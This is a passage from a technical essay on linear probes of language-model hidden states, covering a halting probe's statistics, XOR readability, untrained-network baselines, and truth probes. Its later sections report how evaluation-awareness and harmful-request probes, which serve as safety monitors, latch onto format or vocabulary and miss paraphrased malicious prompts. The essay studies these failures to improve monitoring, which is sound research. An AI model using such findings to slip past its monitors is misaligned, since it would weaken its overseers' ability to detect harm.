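Layer 7 has the highest success rate, but it isn't significant. Its p-value implies a chance rate of about 64%, so a halting probe can flag far more than 37.3% of states. The weak results at layers 20 and 29 don't prove that those probes had memorised, because 48 questions may be too few to detect a modest effect. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, recommend calling such a result underpowered rather than treating it as evidence that there is no effect.

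Each extra layer tested is another chance to get a low p-value by luck. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests and remains valid when the tests are correlated. For the 64-neuron probe, the p-value of 0.008 becomes 0.032 with four layers and 0.064 with eight, so whether it is significant at the 0.05 level depends on whether the four layers without leave-one-out results are counted as tests.

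The ten-neuron result holds up better. Its p-value of 0.00094 rises to 0.0038 when corrected for four layers and to 0.0075 for eight. Doubling 0.0075 to allow for two probe sizes gives 0.015. But these figures assume a chance rate of 37.3%. If the rate is instead 46%, which the number of passes could produce, the p-value corrected for four layers alone is about 0.12.

Such corrections are routine in some probing work. *Refit the Probe* (2026) corrects its eight main tests with the Holm procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven and so on. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) had already measured how misleading it is to report only the best of many classifiers, by running 124 classifier variants on gene data, including data with shuffled labels.

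### Switching off neurons

Aviss also ablated the trained probe, setting some of its neurons or inputs to zero and measuring what changed. The language model's weights and the probe's remaining weights stayed the same.

The 64-neuron probe still scored 117 and flagged all 68 MUST HALT states when all but the ten most influential neurons were set to zero, though its false alarms rose from 32 to 39.

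Neuron 44 contributed 20.4% of the output, more than any other neuron. When Aviss removed it and kept only the other nine large ones, the probe flagged all 68 MUST HALT states but also 279 of the 289 SAFE ones. The score fell to 102, about the same as with one pass for every question. When Aviss instead removed those nine and kept the rest, the probe flagged nothing, ruined 31 right answers and scored 90.

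Aviss concludes that the decision emerges from a balance between the two groups. A simpler explanation is that neuron 44 mostly acts as a constant that pulls the output down, so without it almost every state exceeds the threshold. Removing it barely changes the direction the probe reads, since the probe's effective weights with and without it have a correlation of 0.9954. Raising the threshold after removing the neuron would show whether the other nine can separate the classes alone, but Aviss reports no such test.

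The ablations don't show whether the probe memorised. Ablation identifies the parts of a probe that produce its output, and removing those parts would break a memorised lookup as well as a generalising feature.

### From 5,376 coordinates to 107

To find which hidden-state coordinates the probe needs, Aviss next ranked all 5,376 by the total size of the weights connecting them to the output, kept the top K and set the others to zero.

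| Coordinates kept | Correct answers | Right answers ruined | Questions stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 115 | 2 | 4 |
| 750 | 115 | 2 | 4 |
| 761 | 117 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 117 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,500 | 99 | 22 | 0 |
| 5,376 | 117 | 0 | 4 |

Aviss describes 761 as the smallest number that exactly reproduces the full probe's results and found it by repeatedly halving the range between 750 and 775. That method finds the smallest number only if every larger number also works. Here 1,000 and 1,500 don't, so a number below 750 might also work.

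The result for 1,500 coordinates is the most informative. Adding coordinates to a probe that worked with 761 made it do worse than giving every question one pass. Aviss explains that the coordinates ranked from 1,001 to 1,500 shift the output, and that lower-ranked ones normally cancel the shift. The low-ranked coordinates therefore matter to the full probe, even though setting all of them to zero does no harm. Part of the shift may come from the ablation itself. If a coordinate is usually far from zero, setting it to zero changes the output by nearly the same amount for every state. Replacing it with its average value would avoid this.

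Aviss then greedily pruned the 761 coordinates, testing them one at a time from the lowest-ranked up. If setting a coordinate to zero left the results unchanged, it stayed at zero for the rest of the procedure. Otherwise Aviss restored it and counted it as essential. This removed 654 coordinates and left 107.

The order of the tests can change both which coordinates count as essential and how many do. Suppose coordinates A, B and C add 1, 1 and 2 to an output that must stay at 2 or more. If A is tested first and then B, both can be removed, and only C is essential. If C is tested first, it can be removed, and then A and B are both essential. Something similar may have happened in the probe, since 57 of its 100 highest-ranked coordinates turned out to be removable.

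Aviss's criterion for "unchanged" was also strict. The probe still had to get 117 answers right, ruin none and stop too early on four questions. A coordinate whose removal corrected one of those four mistakes would therefore count as essential. The 107 coordinates are what it takes to preserve one probe's exact record on its training questions, and another random seed or order could give a different set.

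The final figures are also slightly inconsistent. The appendix gives 117 correct answers with only the 107 coordinates, while the main text gives 118. The main text still has four questions stopped too early and no ruined answers, so its figures would add up to 122 solvable questions instead of 121.

### "A pattern, not a hash"

Aviss argues that 107 coordinates are too few for a lookup table covering 48 questions and 357 states, and calls the result "a pattern, not a hash". But identifying one of 48 questions takes only 5.6 bits (log₂ 48), and identifying one of all 121 takes 6.9, so the signs of seven coordinates could in principle be enough. A lookup for halting needs even less information, because it only has to return the right label.

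Cover's theorem gives a better estimate. A linear readout with 107 inputs and a constant has a separation capacity of 216 points. The 357 states come from 157 combinations of question and pass number. If the states within each combination lie close together, the readout has to separate only about 157 points and could almost certainly fit any labelling of them. If all 357 states were unrelated, the chance of fitting random labels would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. That figure assumes the inputs were chosen without using the labels, but Aviss chose the 107 by checking that the probe still gave the right decisions.

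A direct test would be to train the probe on shuffled labels and prune it in the same way. If that probe also shrank to around a hundred coordinates, the small number would not be evidence of a general feature.

### The 107-input probe

Aviss then trained a linear probe on the 107 coordinates alone and repeated the leave-one-out test. The probe classified 39 of the 48 removed questions correctly (81%), with a p-value of 0.000042.

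Aviss doesn't give the chance rate behind this p-value, but the binomial formula implies about 53%, or 189 of the 357 states. If the linear probe flagged that many, random flagging at the same rate would get 25.4 questions right on average, compared with 17.9 at the ten-neuron probe's rate. About 7.5 of the ten additional successes could then come from flagging more states rather than from telling them apart better.

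A more serious problem is that Aviss removed each question from the linear probe's training set but not from the selection of its inputs. Aviss used all 48 questions to train the probe that ranked the coordinates and to decide, one coordinate at a time, which to keep. The choice of the 107 inputs therefore depended on the label of the question that the test was supposed to hide.

This error is called selection bias, and it can be large. Suppose coin tosses decide the labels of 121 questions, each with one state, and the 5,376 coordinates are independent of one another and of the labels. Each coordinate still correlates with the labels by chance, typically by about 0.09. If a researcher keeps the 107 most correlated coordinates, the top 2%, their correlations will be above 0.21 in absolute value. Each question contributed to these correlations, so the selected coordinates tend to agree with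 its label even after the researcher removes it from the training set. Adding up the 107 coordinates, each with the sign of its correlation in the remaining data, would classify about 99% of the removed questions correctly, even though the labels are random. Real coordinates are correlated with one another, which would make the effect smaller.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, demonstrated the same effect with real measurements of the activity of 2,000 genes in 62 tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 normal. They shuffled the labels 20 times, and each time trained a support vector machine and discarded the genes with the smallest weights. The leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes left and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the gene selection inside each round of cross-validation, the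 estimated error was between 40% and 45%, as it should be for meaningless labels.

Their procedure was similar to Aviss's in method and scale. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* calls this the most severe form of leakage between training and validation data, and notes that many publications still contained it after the problem was well known.

With real labels, Ambroise and McLachlan found a smaller bias. When they corrected for selection, the error of a different classifier, which used only a few genes, rose from 6.5% to about 15% on the tumour data and from zero to about 5% on leukaemia data. The 107-input probe's score of 39 out of 48 may also come partly from a real feature, but nobody can tell how much from the score alone.

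Aviss uses this score to answer the objection that the ten-neuron probe's first layer adds capacity, but the score has selection bias and can't settle the question. Aviss also replaced the SiLU function with two alternatives and got the same accuracy, with leave-one-out results that differed by at most one question. The choice of function therefore hardly matters, but that could also be true of a probe that memorised. The original result of 29 out of 48 is still better evidence, because the probes in that test used all 5,376 coordinates.

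### A sounder design

A sounder test would hold out whole questions of both kinds. Ambroise and McLachlan recommend dividing the data into ten parts, because leave-one-out estimates vary more. For each part, the researcher would choose the layer, rank and prune the coordinates, train the probe and set the threshold using only the other nine. *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* follows this order with genes, ranking them again each time a tenth of the samples is set aside. The ten lists of coordinates would probably differ, and their overlap would show whether the 107 are special.

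Recent probing studies already make some of their choices this way, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did with their penalty on large weights. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) avoids choosing a layer by training a probe on nearly every layer and a second classifier on the probes' outputs. It also rescales the coordinates separately within each training set.

A permutation test would replace the doubtful chance rate. The researcher would shuffle the labels among questions with the same number of passes, keep each question's states together, and repeat the whole procedure, including training the probe, searching over layers and pruning. The p-value would not assume independent outcomes and would account for how often the probe flags unfamiliar questions. In simulations for *Excess Separability*, a test that kept the trained probe fixed gave false positives up to 9% of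 the time, compared with 2% for one that retrained it on every shuffle. Hai and Li likewise checked their test by running their full procedure on data without a signal.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists other comparisons, such as randomising the model's weights, and notes that each tests something different. Shuffling the labels tests whether the hidden states are related to halting at all, and randomising the weights would test whether that relation depends on what the language model has learned.

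Even a perfect result on GPQA-Diamond might reflect something particular to that benchmark. For example, if extra passes ruin more answers in chemistry than in physics, a probe that recognises chemistry questions would pass every test described so far. Testing on a second benchmark would help detect this. Aviss has already run MATH-500 in stages, where the model solved 419 of 500 problems with one pass and 30 more with up to four. But labelling the states would also require running every problem with a fixed number of passes, which Aviss did only for GPQA-Diamond. The probe and its threshold would have to stay unchanged after training on GPQA-Diamond, because adjusting them to the new problems would turn those problems into training data.

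## Probes that generalise to features the model need not use: XORs and random networks

If the halting probe did well on a sound held-out test, that would rule out a memorised lookup, but it wouldn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. A hidden state has thousands of coordinates produced by many nonlinear steps, so weighted sums of them can reproduce many functions of the input, including some the model has no apparent use for. A probe for one of those functions can work as well on new inputs as a probe for a property the model's answers depend on.

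### XORs of unrelated features

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that when a language model's hidden states contain two linearly readable features, their XOR may be readable too, even where the model has no obvious reason to compute it. Sam Marks found this implausible and tried to disprove it, but reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) that Shah was right.

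Marks took 1,500 statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and the negation of each. Half of the statements had the prefix "Alice:" and the other half "Bob:", and each negation had the same prefix as its original. The input to the probes was LLaMA-2-13B's hidden state after layer 14 at the final full stop, a vector with 5,120 coordinates. Marks trained the probes by logistic regression on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

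Marks trained a probe to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, which is the XOR of two unrelated features. He got perfect or nearly perfect held-out accuracy for this XOR and every other XOR he tried, including one that used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed".

The probe has more weights (5,121) than training statements (2,400), so only its held-out accuracy counts as evidence. A lookup that matched each held-out statement to the most similar one in training would often have found its negation, which has the same prefix and therefore the opposite XOR label.

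Other people had less success. One commenter put the same two names in front of Amazon reviews and probed a different model. The probes were over 90% accurate on the name and on the review's sentiment, but no better than 75% on their XOR. Another reported that on Pythia-70m, a very small model, XOR probes exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. A probe for "a or b" reaches 75% without any XOR, because "or" and XOR agree on three of the four combinations.

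### How a small product makes an XOR readable

If a and b are each 0 or 1, then

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

No weighted sum of a and b alone can separate the two classes, as the four corners of the square showed earlier. But suppose the hidden state also has a third coordinate that carries a faint trace of the product, so that the state is (a, b, εab) for some small ε. A probe with weights 1, 1 and −2/ε then computes

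z = a + b − (2/ε) × εab = a + b − 2ab

and compares the result with 1/2. Without noise, any ε above zero is enough, however small.

The price is a thin margin. The distance from each of the four states to the boundary is

(1/2) / √(1 + 1 + 4/ε²)

or about ε/4 when ε is small, and no other flat boundary does better. For a probe that reads only a, the distance is 1/2. If each coordinate also has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the large third weight amplifies it, and the noise in the output is about 2σ/ε. The table gives the resulting errors for σ = 0.01.

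| Size of the product (ε) | Third weight | Distance to boundary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.204 | almost none |
| 0.1 | −20 | 0.025 | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | −40 | 0.012 | 11% |
| 0.01 | −200 | 0.0025 | 40% |

In the last row, a probe for "a or b" would do better, with errors on only 25% of inputs.

In high dimensions, however, a probe can pool traces from many coordinates. If k coordinates each carry a trace of size ε with independent noise, together they act like one coordinate with a trace of size ε√k. A trace of 0.01 in each of 5,120 coordinates is therefore equivalent to a trace of 0.72 in a single coordinate. The distance to the boundary rises to 0.16, and the probe makes almost no errors. The noise in real hidden states isn't independent, so the gain is smaller in practice, but a probe can still be nearly perfect when the product is too faint to notice in any one coordinate.

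### Where the product might come from

A commenter called Hoagy proposed that the XOR is a by-product of interference between features. If the model adds a vector u to the state when a is present, but a slightly different vector, u + δ, when b is present too, the contribution is a·u + ab·δ, which contains the product ab. This could happen if the same attention head helps to write both features, because writing one leaves less attention for the other.

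To test whether any stack of nonlinear layers would produce XORs by chance, Marks shuffled the weights within each of LLaMA's parameter matrices. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" in the scrambled model, but the probe for their XOR did not exceed 75% accuracy. Fabien Roger passed artificial vectors through ten random layers and got a more mixed result. XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

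Some of the scrambled model's probes had accuracies well below 50%. Marks attributed this to randomly splitting a small, balanced dataset, which can bias a probe against the held-out examples, as can also happen in leave-one-out testing.

The model may also compute the XOR because it is useful. A model that has judged the plain version of a statement can get the truth of its negation by an XOR with "not". The commenter Gwern suggested that early layers compute many functions in advance because it isn't yet settled which ones later layers will need. Neither account gives a specific reason to combine "true" with "banana". Marks favoured a different explanation, that the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with the XOR, and the probe adds them up.

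A later toy model supports the view that readable XORs can be a by-product. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network to compute "a and b" for every pair of 100 inputs, with only three inputs on at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs, and every neuron contributed to every output. A linear readout of the same neurons can also give the XOR of any pair, though the network was not trained to compute XORs. Freezing the first layer at random values led to a similar pattern of readout weights, so even computing the ANDs did not depend on learned first-layer weights.

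### Do readable XORs spoil other probes?

Marks worried that XORs would stop ordinary probes from generalising. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a ("true") only on statements about geography, so that b ("about geography") is constant. In that data, a XOR b carries the same information as a, so the probe may use both. On another topic, the XOR's relation to a reverses, and the part of the probe that uses the XOR favours the wrong answer.

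This does more harm when the XOR direction is larger. Suppose the two classes are 1 apart along the direction for a and s apart along the direction for the XOR, with both centred on zero. A probe that follows the difference between the class averages has weights 1 and s. Its average outputs for the two classes differ by 1 + s² on the training data and by 1 − s² once b has changed. If s is 1, the probe no longer separates the classes and accuracy falls to 50%. If s is 1/2, the gap shrinks from 1.25 to 0.75, and if there is little noise, the probe still gets everything right.

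In LLaMA, the XOR direction appears to be much smaller than the directions for the two features it combines. Marks found "not" along the first principal component of the hidden states and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements also worked on the "Bob" ones, but truth probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones.

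A readable XOR doesn't necessarily harm generalisation. In the state (a, b, εab), the third coordinate is always zero when b is 0, so a regularised probe trained on such data puts no weight on it and works unchanged when b is 1. Newgas similarly notes that, in the toy network, reading an XOR takes weights of up to 13.3 on groups of neurons, compared with 4 for a single input, so the usual penalties on large weights favour the simple feature.

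### Readable because the model reads it?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) are more optimistic in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Parts of a transformer are linear, including the last step, which turns hidden states into scores for the next token. They argue that a linear part can recover a feature in every context only if the feature always lies in the same subspace, where a linear probe can also find it.

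This explains why a probe should be able to read a feature that the model reads linearly, but it doesn't show that the model linearly reads every feature a probe can read. A feature meets their definition if some weighted sum of the output scores recovers it, whether or not anything in the model computes that sum. A perfectly readable XOR of "Alice" and "not" would also meet the definition.

A model can also use features that are not linearly readable. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output layer on division modulo 97. The model got about 95% of answers right, but a linear probe on the same hidden states got only about 20%.

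In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. A probe with 200 hidden units still predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy from one of these networks, compared with 82.9% from a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% from guessing. The verbs in the probe's training and test sets were different, so a lookup by verb would have failed.

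Most of the information about tense came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started a network of the same type with random embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The pretraining had a different purpose, for which tense may well have been useful.

### What random features can compute

A network with random weights has not been trained, so a probe's success on it cannot be due to features learned in training. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) studies such networks alongside trained image models. Its probes are linear regressions because they predict numerical properties, such as an object's horizontal position. They are scored by R², the share of a property's variance that the probe predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

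Their starting point is a known result about random features. Take d functions of the input, chosen at random and then fixed. Suppose the property z can be written as an average over all the functions that might have been drawn, each with its own weight β:

z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)]

Here x is the input, ω identifies a random function and ψ_ω(x) is its value. A linear probe can imitate this average with the d functions it has:

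ẑ(x) = (1/d) × [β(ω₁)ψ_ω₁(x) + … + β(ω_d)ψ_ω_d(x)]

This is a sample mean, so its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For k properties, the expected total error is at most kK²B²/d, where K is the largest value a random function can take and B² limits the average squared weight. To keep the error below e with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

d ≥ kK²B² / (eδ)

Two properties with K = B = 1 need 4,000 random functions for an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence. Properties that vary in more complicated ways have a larger B and need more.

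Cover's theorem also shows that a probe can succeed without a learned feature, but it concerns a fit to particular training examples. The error here is an average over all inputs, so a probe that finds these weights will pass any held-out test from the same distribution, even though the network has learned nothing.

### Three diagnostics

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this with a "linear world model", in which the chosen properties account for most of the variation in the hidden state. They propose three ways to tell the two apart.

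*Reverse predictivity* turns the probe around. It predicts the hidden state f from the properties z, using the best linear map W and constant μ, and measures the share of the state's variance that this explains:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

If a state contains k properties of variance 1 and M unrelated coordinates of variance s², an ordinary probe can recover the properties perfectly, but reverse predictivity is only k/(k + s²M). With two properties and 998 other coordinates of the same variance, reverse predictivity is 0.002.

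The same measure distinguishes an XOR from the features it combines. Suppose the state is (a, b, 0.1ab), where a and b are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A noiseless probe can read both a and the XOR perfectly from this state. When each feature is used to predict the state instead, a explains 50% of the state's variance and the XOR explains about 0.1%.

With r independent properties, even a perfect linear world model can't have an R²_rev above the share of variance in the state's r largest principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues call this limit the ceiling and report scores as a fraction of it.

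*Spectral concentration* tests whether the properties line up with those leading components, regardless of how much variance each component has:

SC = (1/r) × (R²₁ + R²₂ + … + R²_r)

where R²ᵢ is the share of the i-th component's variance that is linear in the properties.

The third diagnostic, *transfer*, tests whether a probe trained on pictures in one visual style can predict the same properties in another. People already use this kind of test for probes on language models. Unlike the other two diagnostics, transfer requires new data.

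Kutluozen and colleagues warn that a property can score low even when the model represents it faithfully, because the representation may follow a curve. For example, a model might store hue as an angle θ on a circle, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ. The two coordinates determine the hue exactly, but a linear function of θ explains only 30% of their variance.

### Random networks that decode almost perfectly

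In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, the properties are the two coordinates of a random point in a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions scrambles the point, and a small neural network takes the result as input. The simulation compares untrained networks with networks trained to make the two coordinates linearly readable.

The untrained networks reached an R² close to 1 with only about 100 hidden units, so an ordinary probe could no longer distinguish them from trained ones. But reverse predictivity at 1,024 units was about 0.2 for the untrained networks, 0.78 for networks trained without weight decay and 0.99 for those trained with it. Weight decay helps because reading a number from a direction with little variation takes a large weight, like the −2/ε above. Penalising such weights favours networks in which the two coordinates account for most of the variance.

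The other diagnostics were weaker in the widest networks. Spectral concentration for untrained networks rose from 0.16 at four units to 0.71 at 1,024. As width grew, probes trained on these networks using points near the centre also extrapolated better to points further out.

Dividing reverse predictivity by its ceiling also needs care, because the resulting fraction is hard to compare across settings. The two largest components of the untrained 1,024-unit network held only about 25% of its variance, so a reverse predictivity of 0.2 is roughly four fifths of the ceiling. None of the pretrained image models below reaches that fraction.

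### Pretrained image models

For a more realistic test, the team generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one in the Wild West. The scenes have the same layout, with four people and two animals, and the probes had to predict 12 position coordinates. The table compares six pretrained vision transformers with untrained copies. The DINO models learned from unlabelled images, DeiT from labelled ones and CLIP from images with captions. Transfer is the correlation between predicted and true positions in the style the probe was not trained on.

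| Model (pretrained / untrained) | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Fraction of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
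| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Pretraining clearly adds something that random features lack, since reverse predictivity is seven to eleven times higher in the pretrained models. But the 12 positions explain at most about a quarter of the variance. Positions can be decoded from the larger DINOv3 models at least as well as from the small one, even though they explain less of the larger models' variance. On celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, the pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, and untrained ones reached 7% to 11%.

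On simpler images, an untrained network can score higher than a pretrained one. On dSprites, a set of plain shapes on a black background, reverse predictivity was 0.61 for untrained DINOv3 and 0.09 for the pretrained model. Position and size account for much of the variation in these images, so a random network whose representation stays close to its input scores well. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the property. A model with a low score may still use the property, because a direction with little variance can have a large effect on later layers.

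Kutluozen and colleagues did not apply the diagnostics to language models. For most properties that people probe for in these models, such as truth or deception, nobody has a full list of the other factors that vary, so it would be hard to know how much variance to expect from any one factor.

### The untrained-network baseline

A simpler precaution is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) did this with LSTMs, the type of recurrent network used in ELMo. Its probes had 1,000 hidden units and predicted parts of speech and supertags. The 1,327 supertags describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

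With all the training data, the untrained LSTM was only 3 percentage points behind the best of the trained LSTMs on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. With 1% of the data, it fell below a baseline that gives each word its most common tag, while the best trained LSTM lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recognising the neighbouring words and memorising which tags went with which combinations. When they trained probes to identify those neighbours from the hidden state, the untrained network did better than every trained one. Its high tagging score therefore came largely from a lookup, whereas the trained networks had made the tags themselves easier to read. A lookup needs many examples, so repeating the comparison with less data is an easy way to expose that difference, but it doesn't always find one. *Controlled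 Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, cut the training labels to 10% and found no general advantage for pretrained models.

When a probe does as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, its score is no evidence that training produced the feature. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes for how drug-like a molecule is scored 0.586 on a trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so training had taught it something that these probes didn't detect. The similar scores also don't show whether the trained network uses the property, since a network can use information that was readable before training.

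The baseline score depends on how the probe is fitted. Kutluozen and colleagues at first used the same penalty on large weights for the pretrained and untrained networks, which gave untrained DINOv3 an R² of 0.33. The untrained network's features vary far less than the pretrained model's, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and the penalty lowered its score more. Choosing the penalty separately for each network by cross-validation raised the untrained network's R² to 0.66.

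One random network may also be unrepresentative. In the EEG study, two untrained copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, which is larger than many of the gains attributed to pretraining. Probing several random copies would give a range for comparison.

A network with random weights still preserves some information about the input, because each token has its own embedding and similar inputs produce similar states. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in three language models and found average scores between 0.76 and 0.84 after training, against 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights. It attributes what remains readable with random weights to the embeddings. An untrained copy therefore gives a baseline for the combined contribution of the architecture and the input, and a probe on the input alone would help to separate the two.

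If a probe does much better on the trained network than on a random one, training has made the property easier to read, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe for Marks's XOR of "Alice" and "not" easily beats this kind of baseline, and nobody has identified anything the model does with the XOR.

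## Truth, deception and reasoning probes: from held-out examples to new datasets

Held-out examples usually come from the same dataset as the training examples, so they share its wording, format and topics. A probe that relies on a cue peculiar to that dataset, like the word "not" in the earlier example, can therefore score well on them, but it would score worse on a dataset without that cue. Many truth and deception probes do much worse on a new dataset than on held-out examples from the old one.

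### A truth direction built on memorised facts

Some truth probes may nevertheless read a general feature. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) shows how such a feature can form in transformers small enough to analyse. Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. One example is "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". In a fraction ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random.

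The first pair therefore reveals whether to expect a correct second attribute. With many possible attributes, a model that uses this clue lowers its average loss on the last token by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

which is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In the main experiment, a model with one attention layer learned facts about 512 subjects, with ρ at 0.99. It memorised them within about 1,000 batches, but it still predicted the stored attribute with near certainty after a false first pair. A linear probe could not separate true sequences from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or a million sequences. The separation appeared abruptly, at roughly the same time as the model became less confident in the stored attribute on false sequences.

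The model can't have done this by storing a list of falsehoods. By then it had seen about 10,000 false sequences, containing 20,000 random pairs, while more than 260,000 wrong pairs were possible. Most of the false pairs in the probe's data were therefore new to the model.

Instead, it compares each attribute with the one it has stored. In a simplified version of the model, with all coefficients set to 1, the layer adds four vectors to the state after reading subject x and attribute y:

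−e(x) + e(the subject that y belongs to) + u(the stored attribute of x) − u(y)

If y is correct, the vectors cancel in pairs. If y is wrong, the four vectors are perpendicular and their sum has length 2. These vectors point in different directions for each fact, so no flat boundary can yet separate true from false.

The next step, normalisation, creates the separation by rescaling the whole state to length 1. Suppose the state also has a fixed part of length 1. In a true sequence, nothing else remains, so the fixed part keeps its length. In a false one, the total length is √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, so rescaling shrinks the fixed part to about 0.45. A probe that measures only the fixed part can separate the two classes for every fact.

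This feature is general in that the probe uses the same direction for every fact, but the direction is informative only about facts the model has memorised. "True" here means only that an attribute matches the one that appeared most often in the training data, so a popular misconception would count as true.

The same two phases appeared in small transformers trained on English sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested LLaMA3-8B, a pretrained model, on sentences about the languages people speak. Putting two false sentences before a prompt, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely. A linear probe separated true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers. Adding the difference between the average true and false states at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. The model therefore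 seems to use this direction, though it may have learned it differently from the small transformers.

The evidence that tracking truth like this helps a model predict real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But this label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, and an accurate article can mention many of those.

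### Cues that pass a held-out test

The test on LLaMA3-8B covered one kind of fact, so it doesn't show whether the direction carries over to other topics. A probe trained on a single source of data may have found a feature much narrower than truth.

Researchers use evaluation-awareness probes to detect whether a model distinguishes a test from a real request. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained one in the usual way, labelling questions from three benchmarks "evaluation" and users' chats "deployment". At layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the chats as evaluation.

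Devbunova then had another model rewrite the chats as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe labelled 94.5% of these as evaluation. In training it had learned to label the original chats as deployment, so a lookup by content would have labelled the rewritten versions as deployment too. Rewriting the chats in an academic tone, without the templates, caused almost no errors, so the probe was detecting the template.

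Devbunova added rewritten chats to the deployment class and lines from a dialogue benchmark to the evaluation class to break the link between format and label. The new probe mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten chats and recognised all the dialogue lines. Devbunova concludes that the probe had learned the underlying concept.

That conclusion is too strong because the training and test data came from the same four sources. If each source forms a tight cluster, the probe in effect has to separate only four points. Four free weights can produce any labelling of four points in general position, so the probe could be a lookup by dataset. It also labelled all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment, although both datasets exist only to test models.

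Probes for harmful requests have similar problems. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, and the probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts. A naive Bayes classifier, which counts only words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on the same kind of data, usually over 95%.

The probes' accuracy often fell sharply on new datasets. One probe, trained on Gemma 3 27B, was 99.4% accurate on held-out prompts but detected none of the malicious prompts in HarmBench. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because the same probe flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in another new dataset.

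Wang and colleagues looked for the cue by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 79% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts, but only 4% once GPT-4o had paraphrased them as well. These results are better evidence than the naive Bayes result, since two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons. The probes also responded to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with sinister vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

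### Reasoning and recall from different question sets

Cues are hard to avoid when the two classes come from different question sets. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that separates questions a model must reason about from questions it can answer from memory:

r = average state on reasoning questions − average state on recall questions

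The reasoning questions included math word problems from GSM8K and its translated version, MGSM. The recall questions included short factual questions from PopQA and Chinese humanities exams. Hong and colleagues divided the questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects, between the two classes. GPT-4o scored each question for how much reasoning it needed, and they split the questions at a score of 0.5.

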